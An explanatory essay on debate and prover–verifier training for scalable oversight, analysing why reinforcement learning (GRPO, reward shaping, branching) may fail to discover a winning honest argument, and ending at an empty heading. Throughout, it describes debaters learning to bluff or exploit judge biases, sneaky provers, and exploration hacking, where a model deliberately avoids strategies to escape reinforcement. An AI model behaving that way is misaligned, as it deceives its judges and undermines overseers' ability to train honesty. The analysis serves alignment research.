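# Why reinforcement learning may fail to find a winning honest argument

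## Debate, provers and the honest strategy that training is meant to find

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model answers, a person or a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works only as well as the scoring. A sum or a short program is easy to score accurately, but whoever scores a long proof or a security review of a large code base may be unable to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and debate is one of the older proposals for solving it. In a debate, two AI players argue before a human or machine judge, whose verdict determines their reward. Proponents hope that the player who tells the truth will have the easier job.

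Even if an honest argument would win the debate, training can still produce players who argue dishonestly, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model already produces. If no player ever makes the winning honest argument, training can't reward it.

### Two games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate. Two players see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge may well prefer the warmer place. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only one path through an enormous tree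 of possible arguments, and the judge has to understand only where that path ends. If both players choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can judge which of two Go professionals is stronger from a single game between them.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, with a reasonably fast program as the judge. Alone, the program can settle only questions that can be computed quickly, but when it judges a debate between perfect players it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. The proof assumes that the players have unlimited computing power.

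"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The players were not trained; a tree search chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The result is therefore evidence about whether honesty wins under nearly perfect play in a game small enough to search, not about whether debate training works.

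A prover–verifier game has one persuader instead of two. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct, and the verifier is rewarded for being correct. Their incentives therefore align when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no. The aim is a way of checking that is complete (for every true "yes", some message convinces the verifier) and sound (no message convinces it of a false one). To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. On a toy signalling task, the verifier never accepted a false claim, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover had a precision of zero.

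Newer versions use language models on both sides. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the prover's work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a "translator", which rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. A "sneaky" translator tries to get wrong answers accepted. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes something close to a prover–verifier game in practice, in which a language-model verifier helped train a proof-writing model, and a further check caught many of the nonexistent flaws that the verifier reported.

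An honest strategy in either game defends only true answers, uses valid arguments, and points out only real flaws. It is a winning strategy if, when played well, it does at least as well as any dishonest strategy against every opponent.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) converts a judge's verdict into a numerical reward. One player writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the other criticises it. The same model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. A weaker model, frozen throughout training, votes eight times on who won. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, less any penalties for length or format. The reward calculation does not use the correct answer.

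The model under training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible next message a probability. It begins as the starting model, which has already learned from a large body of text and often from some fine-tuning. Training then repeats a loop. The policy plays out a number of complete exchanges, or rollouts, and the algorithm compares the reward of each with the average of comparable rollouts. The difference is the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general form of the update, which with the advantage A reads:

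Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the text so far, a for the policy's response, and πθ(a | s) for the probability the policy gave that response. The gradient term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the response more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

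When a model attempts the same debate four times, each attempt's advantage can be calculated as its reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the average reward of the other three. If one attempt wins, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, each loss has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and the winning speech becomes more likely. If all four lose, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that, under several standard algorithms, a prompt on which the model produces no correct rollout contributes no gradient. If the reward is a share of votes instead of a bare win or loss, the weights can still change when every attempt loses, because one losing speech may get more votes than another. The update then favours the speech that came closest to persuading the judge, which may not be the most honest one.

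The formula has no term for a response that never occurred. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which is about language models that refine a whole text at once, explains that only sampled trajectories get a direct signal, and that of two equally good routes, the one that happens to come up more often early on receives more positive updates and so comes up even more often. Training can also affect unsampled responses indirectly, because all responses depend on the same weights. A policy that gets better at finding errors in short proofs may also get better at finding them in long proofs, where it has never succeeded, but no reward checks these indirect effects. Exploration, which means trying moves whose reward is not yet known, is in current practice mostly random sampling from the policy itself.

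### A proof with one false step

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. One player says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and they gradually narrow the dispute to an inference simple enough for the judge to check.

A simplified debate shows how rarely a policy in training might find a winning honest argument. A long written proof contains exactly one false step. A defender argues that the proof is sound, and an honest critic argues that it is not. To convince the judge, the critic must name the false step and then make ten correct moves in a row while the defender rebuts each one. If the critic's policy makes each correct move with probability p, independently of the others, it wins with probability p¹⁰ once it has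 named the false step. That is about 35% at p = 0.9 and 1 in 1,024 at p = 0.5. If the critic must also pick the step blindly out of a thousand, its chance of winning at p = 0.5 drops to about one in a million.

A winning honest strategy clearly exists here, and a critic that knows it only has to cite one line and give ten short replies. But a critic with p = 0.5 that already knows which step to name has only a 6% chance of winning even once in 64 rollouts on this proof.

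### What an equilibrium promises

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own. "Honesty wins at equilibrium" therefore means that if both players had reached such a point, they would be playing honestly. This claim does not depend on the starting point, the learning rule or the number of rollouts. The critic that always finds the ten right moves is playing an equilibrium strategy whether the starting model had p = 0.9 or p = 0.01. From the outset, Irving and colleagues listed two separate hopes, that equilibria would be honest and that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights just described) would find an approximate equilibrium.

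Much of the theory since then has dealt with equilibria. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticize this focus in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, because the existence of a winning strategy "does not imply that the winning strategy can be found". They prove this with a very small debate, in which a proposer answers 0 or 1 to a single question and attaches one of two certificates. The good certificate makes the verdict the true answer regardless of what the responder says, while the bad one makes the verdict whatever the responder says. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and certificate that wins and drops any that loses. If the responder always echoes the proposer, then one time in four the proposer opens with the wrong answer and the bad certificate, wins, and repeats that wrong answer in every later round. It never tries the true answer with the good certificate,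 which would win against any responder. If the responder always contradicts the proposer, the proposer goes through 1.5 losing combinations on average before settling on the true answer.

The echoing responder is admittedly an odd opponent. Lechner and colleagues can call it optimal because they score responders by their worst case, in which every responder loses every round, so all of them tie. Their remedy is to score a responder only on losses it could have avoided. A responder trained to maximize its average reward would learn to contradict soon after first trying it. But this objection doesn't refute the mechanism, in which the proposer keeps giving a false answer that wins and has no reason to try another.

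Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the honest protocol in their signalling task, provided that every possible message starts with a probability above zero. A language model gives practically every speech some probability above zero, so in theory the condition holds for debate too. But the prover in their experiment chose among only 16 symbols and trained on batches of 2,000, where every symbol appears unless its probability is already tiny, whereas a one-in-a-million line of argument would rarely appear in a batch that size. They also show that when both sides choose at once, the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. Training could settle there because neither side can start a useful exchange alone.

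### Four ways for honesty to lose

When dishonest players are winning more often at the end of a training run, any of four things may have happened, and the final win rates alone are not enough to determine which.

The judge may be so poor that no honest strategy wins. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by what one already believes rather than by its logic, and about arguments that depend on concepts the judge cannot grasp. With such a judge, a critic can identify the false step, make every move the honest strategy requires and still lose. Better exploration would make this worse, because training would find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

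A winning honest strategy may also exist but need more computation than any real player has. The PSPACE result allows for this, and later theory has tried to rule it out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the players need only polynomial time, so their work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For any true claim within the protocol's scope, some strategy wins with probability at least 2/3 against every opponent, but the scope is limited to computations that tolerate small errors in intermediate probabilities. Outside such protocols, the worry remains that a player could use an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither player can find with feasible computation.

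A winning honest strategy may also take little compute to play, yet training may never sample it. This is the case for the critic with p = 0.5. The polynomial-time guarantee does not help, because it limits the compute needed to play the strategy, not the number of rollouts needed to find it. If wins are rare enough, finding the strategy becomes infeasible in practice. At p = 0.1, with a thousand steps to guess among, the critic would need about ten trillion rollouts per win, which no developer will pay for.Such a strategy still differs from one that requires an infeasible search to play. A better starting model or a few worked examples can help training find a strategy it has missed, but nobody can write those examples if no feasible search would find the false step.

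Finally, the players may learn the honest strategy and then lose it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, after which one player goes back to lying and wins for a while. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such cycles as a limitation of self-play, the training of an agent against copies of itself. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions, though this means playing many games against weak opponents. Of the four failures, this is the easiest to diagnose afterwards, since the training logs will contain the honest wins.

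### Where the gap sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for an AI research agent that learns honesty through debate. Its first main claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither player could do noticeably better on average with different weights. This is an equilibrium between policies, not between moves in a single debate. The claim requires that an efficient pair of models exists at such an equilibrium. Training must also have settled at a local equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its weights slightly, and that local equilibrium must be close to the global one.

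Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the honest strategy exists, and they require only that one player need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the other. Such a proof would address the problem of infeasible strategies. As evidence that training has settled, they would accept diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look reasonable. But a critic that has never won against the long proof also has a flat reward curve, so the case depends mainly on the last subclaim.

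They acknowledge that they have little support for the claim that training will find the equilibrium. Fast algorithms can find the equilibria of games in which one player commits first, but only if the strategies fit in a table, and those of a debate do not. They add that the search might be slow because a model may know something through heuristics that would take a huge tree of deductive argument to spell out. They also concede that gradient descent may stop at a local optimum and never reach the equilibrium, and they have no good evidence that it won't.

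They give more attention to exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They rank it as the main danger, though they call this "mostly a hunch", and describe the lack of exploration guarantees (evidence that training did not leave a much better-rewarded strategy untried) as a "major gap". The long proof gives some reason to doubt the ranking, because a critic with p = 0.5 misses the honest win without deliberately avoiding it.

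## Why one verdict at the end of a long exchange teaches so little

Even a critic that knows which step of the long proof is false needs ten right replies in a row. If each reply is right with probability p, the critic plays the whole honest line with probability q = p¹⁰. As p falls, q falls steeply, from 0.107 at p = 0.8 to about 0.001 (1 in 1,024) at p = 0.5.

A group of 16 comparable rollouts contains at least one honest win with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶, which is 84% at p = 0.8 and 1.6% at p = 0.5. The weaker critic still succeeds at any single reply half the time, but its groups contain a win to learn from about fifty times less often.

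Once a critic starts to win, the same steepness can help it improve quickly, since raising p from 0.5 to 0.55 multiplies q by 2.6. Until then, the reward does not reflect progress, because a debate with nine right replies and a debate with none both count as defeats.

### What happens to a group of defeats

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against the others in its group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system built on GRPO, gives the advantage of rollout i as

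Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where G is the number of rollouts in the group, the r's are their rewards and std is the standard deviation. If one debate in 16 ends in a win, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24. The win gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each defeat about −0.26. If all 16 end in defeat, the advantages are all zero, just as they were with four attempts and the simpler formula. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, so implementations add a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero.)

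With rewards of 1 and 0, and without the division by the standard deviation, the whole update for a group with k wins simplifies to

(k/G) · (1 − k/G) · (average winner − average loser)

Here "average winner" means the average direction that moves the weights to make the winning rollouts more likely, and likewise for the losers. The factor in front is zero when no rollouts win or all of them do. It is largest when half win, so *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) tries to keep training problems near a 50% success rate. A critic that wins one debate in 1,024 gets, on average, 1/256 of the factor it would get at 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare win more weight, but a group without a win still provides no learning signal.

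Groups like this are common even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer without a judge. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on a standard training set of about 17,000 problems. In 32 attempts at each problem, the model found a correct answer to fewer than half of them. Some attempts probably failed because they ran past the limit of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), since a cut-off solution counts as wrong. For their own set of hard problems, Qu and colleagues therefore allowed 32,000 tokens and up to 128 attempts, and they still found many that the model almost never solved.

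They also tried the obvious ways of making the model explore more. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more next tokens. The model soon became close to random and solved no more problems than before. Loosening the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare success had much the same effect. Rewarding the model for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, did worse than ordinary training, and worse still for larger k. That isn't surprising, because when all k attempts fail, the pass@k objective gives the model no more to learn from than the ordinary one.

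When Qu and colleagues mixed in easier problems, progress on the hard ones sped up at first but then levelled off below what training on hard problems alone achieved. They attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of training to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns reward. In a small demonstration with one easy and one hard problem, the model trained on the hard problem alone scored nothing until it happened to succeed once, then learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem stalled its learning. A debate critic would face the same mixture if its training set contained both short proofs, where it often wins, and long ones. Giving the model the opening of a known solution did work, but that method belongs with demonstrations.

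### One score for every move

Even if the critic wins, the verdict doesn't reveal which replies won the debate. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when reward arrives only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the decisive reply gets the same credit as the polite preamble. Working out which moves deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and GRPO does it only between rollouts, not within them.

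Defeats have the same problem. At p = 0.8, a critic that continues after a mistake gets an average of 7.8 of its ten replies right in a debate that it loses. The update makes all ten less likely, including the right ones. Over a whole group, training still favors right replies, because every reply in an honest win is right, compared with only about 78% of those in defeats. But for any given reply, the defeats cancel all but about 22% of what the win contributes.

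Suppose we knew the critic's true chance of winning from every position and credited each reply with how much it raised that chance. At p = 0.5, a correct first reply raises the chance from 1/1,024 to 1/512, while a correct tenth reply raises it from 1/2 to 1. The first reply would get a credit of about 0.001 and the tenth a credit of 0.5, although the honest argument needs both equally. An early reply adds little to the chance of winning until the critic can follow it with the right later replies. Even ideal credit assignment would therefore teach the last reply first and work backwards, and it could teach that last reply only from the few debates in which the critic got every earlier reply right.

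Older algorithms train a second network to estimate the chance of success from each intermediate position. GRPO saves computation by using the group's average from the starting position throughout. Mishra and colleagues call the resulting error a bias that grows with each turn of a long exchange. That description is fair for the estimated credit of a single move but too strong for the update as a whole, since, as they show, subtracting a quantity fixed before the move leaves the average gradient unchanged. The error behaves like noise and would average out with enough wins, but the critic with p = 0.5 gets one honest win per 64 groups, so there are very few wins to average over.

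They also measured the updates of a four-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. The gradients lay mostly along two directions (an effective rank of about two), whether the comparison used two, four or eight rollouts per problem. Larger groups gave a better estimate of those directions and the model learned faster, but the verdicts still provided only a contrast between winning and losing rollouts.

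### In a debate, somebody always wins

Unlike a mathematics problem that the model can't solve, which yields no reward, a debate always has a winner. If the two players are about equally persuasive, as two copies of one model often are, each wins about half the time, which is where the factor (k/G)(1 − k/G) peaks. Debate therefore largely avoids the problem of empty groups. But the full-strength update reinforces whatever decided the verdict, which may have been clearer prose or a more confident tone.

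Even a small rate of judge error can produce far more wins for the critic than the honest line does. Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time, whether or not the critic has made its case. With q = 0.001, the critic wins honestly in 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 of debates and through judge error in 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.1, so fewer than 1% of its wins come from the honest line. The table repeats the calculation for better critics.

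| Chance p of each right reply | Chance q of the whole honest line | Groups of 16 with at least one honest line | Share of the critic's wins that are honest, at 10% judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 37% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.9% |

These mistaken wins would be hard to spot afterwards. The proof does contain a false step, so a verdict against it is correct even if the critic named the wrong line or bluffed. Anyone who checks verdicts against the correct answers will count such a win as a success for debate.

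The judge's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. If the judge errs at random, the honest line still earns 0.9 on average and everything else earns 0.1. The mistaken wins reward a different bad speech each time, so their effects mostly cancel over many groups. They slow learning but don't reverse it. But if the judge errs in favour of long speeches, for example, those speeches keep winning and training makes them more common. This starts with the first groups, well before the critic with p = 0.5 gets its first honest win. Kenton and colleagues saw a preference for length dominate their early experiments until they capped the critic's word count.

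Averaging the eight votes for each debate reduces random error. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a speech that fails to make its case scores 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and a complete honest line of argument averages 0.90. A debate containing that line would therefore be easy to pick out in a group of 16. But averaging doesn't make such a debate more likely to occur, and it doesn't correct systematic errors. If a trick fools the judge every time, all eight votes will be wrong.

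The overall win rate doesn't show what the players are learning either. In self-play both players change at once, so the rate can stay near one half whether both learn to argue honestly, both learn to mislead, or neither learns anything. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own curves, so they played saved versions of the solver and critic against versions from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first quarter. After that, the small differences between neighbouring versions followed no clear trend. This is better evidence than a flat win rate that learning had levelled off, but the test compares only strategies that the run produced.

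In another of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway, but leave the cause open. Either problem would probably slow learning, because a speech's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. If nothing changes the judge's verdict, every speech gets the same score and so an advantage of zero, while a noisy judge gives different scores for reasons unrelated to the speeches.

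### Paying for changes in the judge's mind

If a single late verdict teaches too little, one could pay the players along the way. Reward shaping adds such intermediate payments, and done carelessly it changes what the best strategy is: a player that earns a bonus for each objection will raise objections forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of payment that avoids this. Attach a number Φ, the potential, to every position, and for each move from position s to position s′ pay

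F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, which one can set to 1 in a debate of fixed length. They proved that these payments leave the best policy of a single learner unchanged, and that any other form may fail to do so unless one knows more about the problem.

A natural potential for debate is the judge's interim belief. After each speech, the judge estimates the probability that the critic is right, and the critic's reward is the change in that estimate. If the estimate starts at 0.30, rises to 0.45 after one speech and falls to 0.40 after the next, the critic gains 0.15 and then loses 0.05. The defender's reward is the negative of the critic's, so the game stays zero-sum.

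Over a complete debate, these payments telescope. Each interim belief enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and if the potential is set to zero when the debate ends, only the starting belief remains:

shaped total = verdict reward − Φ(s₀)

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this identity to extend the guarantee to several learners. The judge's starting belief, Φ(s₀), is fixed before anyone speaks, so a player gains exactly as much from switching strategy with the payments as without them. Shaping therefore preserves every equilibrium and creates no new ones.

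Ng's potential-based shaping can still change which equilibrium the players find. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game in which the first player can settle for a safe reward of 9 or enter a position where both players earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the learners coordinated on 10 in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured coordination raised that to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatched choices lowered it to 0%, but those players always settled on the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium, and never on the mismatch. A third group got bonuses for mismatching that did not have Ng's form, and these players learned to mismatch and lose 10 each time.

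That result is encouraging for anyone hoping to steer debaters toward an honest equilibrium, but it doesn't carry over to GRPO as it stands. All the debates in a group start from the same position, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every total, and comparing each total with the group's mean cancels it out. Sixteen defeats that began with the judge at 0.30 now score −0.30 each and still have an advantage of zero. Devlin and Kudenko's players used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action looks in each position and updates it after every move. They show that for such a learner, shaping is equivalent to filling in the table with Φ before training starts, but GRPO only compares whole rollouts and has no such table.

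There are two ways to give the shaping rewards some effect. One is to leave the judge's final belief in the total instead of setting it to zero, so that a narrow defeat scores above a heavy one. This gives up the guarantee, and scoring by the share of eight votes already has roughly the same effect. The other is to credit each speech with the change in belief it produces. If Φ were the true chance that the current policy goes on to win, this change would be exactly the reward the perfect scorekeeper would give. But the judge's belief is only an opinion about an unfinished argument. An honest critic may need three speeches to establish definitions before the error becomes visible, and those speeches might not change the judge's belief at all.

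*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that step-by-step rewards can interact badly with GRPO. The models act in text-based environments such as ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They receive a reward of 10 for finishing a task and a small extra reward whenever their predictions of the next observation improve. These extra rewards have the difference form and can add at most 0.1 to an episode. Even so, performance collapsed in eleven runs with different model sizes and settings. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

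The cause was the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the small payments are the only thing that varies. Scaling them by a coefficient λ multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by λ, and it cancels:

λ(sᵢ − mean(s)) / (λ · std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

Wang confirmed this with two changes. Cutting λ tenfold left the advantages about as large as before, and removing only the division restored performance to that of a model trained without the shaping rewards. The telescoping sum did not prevent the problem, because this implementation compared individual steps rather than episode totals. The experiment is an imperfect test of shaping with a judge's belief, because the potential scored the policy's own predictions, which broke a condition of Ng's theorem that a frozen judge would satisfy.

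The same arithmetic can apply when the reward is a share of votes. Suppose 16 speeches all fail, but one gets a single stray vote out of eight and the other 15 get none. After division by the standard deviation, that speech gets an advantage of about 3.9, the same as an honest speech that wins unanimously while the other 15 get no votes. Without the division, its advantage would be an eighth of the unanimous winner's. Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether their runs were open to this problem.

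If the judge learns too, as the verifier does in many prover–verifier games, the potential of the same position can change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the earlier proofs assume a fixed potential.

### Branching from a shared opening

Kenton and colleagues use a simpler way to narrow down which speeches get credit. For each training prompt, they pick one turn of the debate at random and play the debate up to it once. The policy then produces several alternative speeches for that turn, and each version of the debate continues to a verdict. Only these alternative speeches enter the update, so speeches before that turn are no longer penalized for a later blunder. Since the alternatives share everything that came before, a difference in reward can come only from the speech itself, what followed it, or noise in the judge's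 verdict.

Branching solves much of the credit problem in debates of two or three turns, such as theirs, but it helps less with discovery in a long debate. The opening is sampled from the same policy as the rest of the debate. If each of the critic's replies has a 0.5 chance of being right and the critic branches at its sixth, the first five are all right only one time in 32. Otherwise, no branch can complete the honest line. Averaged over a random choice among the ten replies, about 1.1% of groups of 16 branches contain an honest win, compared with 1.6% for 16 separate debates. Branching requires about 42% fewer critic replies per group, so it does slightly better for the same number of replies. Both rates are still too low to build a training run on. The odds are much better if the opening is known to be good, but then somebody has to supply it.

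Branching can also estimate the scorekeeper's numbers directly, by playing many continuations from a position and counting the wins. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that for any policy, if each move is rewarded by how much it raises that policy's expected result, the strategy that maximizes these rewards is also best for the original task. Rewarding moves by the expected result itself can lead to a worse strategy. But the estimates can require many continuations. After a right first reply, the critic with p = 0.5 wins one continuation in 512, and after a wrong one it never wins, so on average it takes 512 continuations before the right reply shows any advantage.

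### Is it really the single verdict that hurts?

Most people would expect feedback on each step to work better than one score at the end, and early experiments supported this. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models, which learn to score solutions. Some were trained on labels for each step and others on a single label per solution. Each model then picked the best of 500 attempts at a mathematics problem, and those trained on steps chose better at every size of training set. Labels based only on checking the final answer were the weakest, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. However, the experiment tested how well models choose among finished solutions, so it does not directly show what a policy would discover in training.

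Jia and colleagues challenge this intuition. Their main theorem concerns learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, where each attempt comes only with its total reward. They fit a reward for every step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then give these rewards to any algorithm that uses step-by-step rewards. The extra data this requires grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The method works because, in good data, attempts reach the same position by many routes and leave it by many others. A wrong division of the total among the steps might match the recorded totals for some of these combinations by luck, but not for all of them.

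The theorem depends on "good data", which means that no combination of position and move can be much more frequent under the strategy of interest than in the recorded data. The largest ratio between these two frequencies measures how good the data are. If each right reply earned its own point, a position would only need to record which reply the critic was on, and for a critic with p = 0.5 the ratio would be 2. A total out of ten would then be nearly as informative as ten separate marks. In the actual debate, the critic wins only if it makes no mistakes, so a position must also record whether the critic has already made one. Only one in 1,024 recorded debates is still flawless after ten replies, so the ratio is 1,024.

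With language models, merging positions is unlikely to reduce this number, because a position is the entire text so far and hardly any two debates share one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they apply their result to a related training method, that covering every position in text amounts to covering every complete exchange. Their theorem therefore changes the explanation for the difficulty but does not remove it. The honest line is hard to learn mainly because the policy so rarely plays it, which depends on the starting model's coverage. The lateness of the reward adds comparatively little to the difficulty.

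However, giving a reward only at the end can sometimes make learning much harder. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data. The paper first gives an algorithm that learns from final rewards alone almost as efficiently as existing methods learn from step rewards, provided that some fixed spread of positions and moves would cover everything the candidate strategies might do. Instead of sampling at random, the algorithm repeatedly picks the strategy that could still turn out best given what it has seen. Nobody knows how to run the required optimization for a large language model. The paper then constructs a family of problems with only two steps, in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with a reward after each step, but exponentially in d with one combined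 reward at the end.

Marking each reply separately would help the critic with p = 0.5. If the judge could tell right replies from wrong ones, nearly every group of 16 would contain both right and wrong first replies, and training could start there and work forwards. But debate is appealing because the judge needs to understand only the point where the argument ends. To mark the third of ten replies in a dispute about unfamiliar mathematics, the judge would have to know where the argument should go, and a judge who knew that would hardly need the debate.

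## How a half-learned honest argument loses to a plausible false one

A critic that has identified the false step in the long proof can open by naming it, but must then give ten correct replies in a row. Or it can attack a sound but intricate step with an objection that only sounds right. The honest opening always wins with perfect play, but reinforcement learning compares the two openings as the critic currently plays them, mistakes included.

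### A threshold at 93%

Let h be the probability that the critic opens honestly. The honest line wins with probability p¹⁰, as before. Suppose that the false line wins half of its debates against the current defender. The critic's overall win rate is then

J = h · p¹⁰ + (1 − h) · 0.5

A language model assigns each option a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two openings only the difference between their logits matters. Call it θ, so that h = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of the win rate with respect to θ is

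∂J/∂θ = h(1 − h)(p¹⁰ − 0.5)

Suppose a critic must get ten replies right to win with an honest argument, and gets each one right with probability p. At p = 0.9, the honest argument wins 35% of the time, so training makes honest openings rarer. At p = 0.95, it wins 60% of the time, and honest openings become more common. The direction changes where the honest argument wins half the time, at p = 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933. A critic that gets 90% of its replies right therefore learns to bluff, even though most people would call it good at honest argument.

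The same expression is the covariance between opening honestly and winning. Biologists use such a covariance in the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its effect on reproductive success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive that equation for reinforcement learning in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models that they trained with GRPO. Whether honesty spreads during training therefore depends on its covariance with winning in the debates that the policy currently plays.

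### Practice depends on the opening

The critic could still save the honest line by getting better at the ten replies. But it practises them only when it opens honestly. If a single skill lies behind all ten, with its own logit φ, the slope for that skill is

∂J/∂φ = 10 · h · p¹⁰ · (1 − p)

When h halves, so does the practice on the replies. With fewer honest openings, the replies improve more slowly, so the honest line stays below the threshold for longer and h falls further.

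Even so, p keeps rising as long as h is above zero. If every update followed the exact average slope, p would eventually pass 0.933 and honest openings would recover. How rare they become before that depends on where p starts. The table assumes that the critic starts with h = 50% and learns openings and replies at the same rate. The last column treats the ten replies as separate skills, each getting a tenth of the push.

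| Starting p | Honest win rate at the start | Lowest share of honest openings, one shared skill | Lowest share, ten separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 49% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 38% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 14% | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1 in 700 | practically zero |

At p = 0.9, the setback is mild if the replies can improve as fast as the choice of opening, and honesty is in real danger only if something keeps the replies from improving that fast. At p = 0.8 with separate skills, honest openings become so rare that only about one in 190 groups of 16 debates contains any. A calculation based on averages still shows honesty recovering, but an actual training run would probably end first.

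### What moves the threshold

The model assumes that the critic has only two openings, that its replies succeed or fail independently, that the false line never gets better or worse, and that a single wrong reply loses the debate. These are strong assumptions, and the last is harsh. If the critic still won a quarter of the debates in which it named the right step and then gave a wrong reply, the honest opening would win 51% of the time at p = 0.9, and training would favour it.

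If the false line wins with probability f instead of one half, the threshold becomes f^(1/10). A defender or judge that cut f to 0.3 would lower the threshold to 0.887, and one that cut f to 0.1 would lower it to 0.794. Because of the tenth root, even a large improvement in the judge lowers the threshold only modestly.

A stronger defender may also make honest replies harder. Suppose it cuts f from 0.5 to 0.3 but also lowers p from 0.9 to 0.85. The honest line then wins only 20% of the time, against 30% for the false line, so h still falls. The false line can also improve, since the critic practises it in a fraction 1 − h of debates. If practice raised f to 0.7, each honest reply would need to succeed 96.5% of the time for the honest line to match it.

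### Slow escapes

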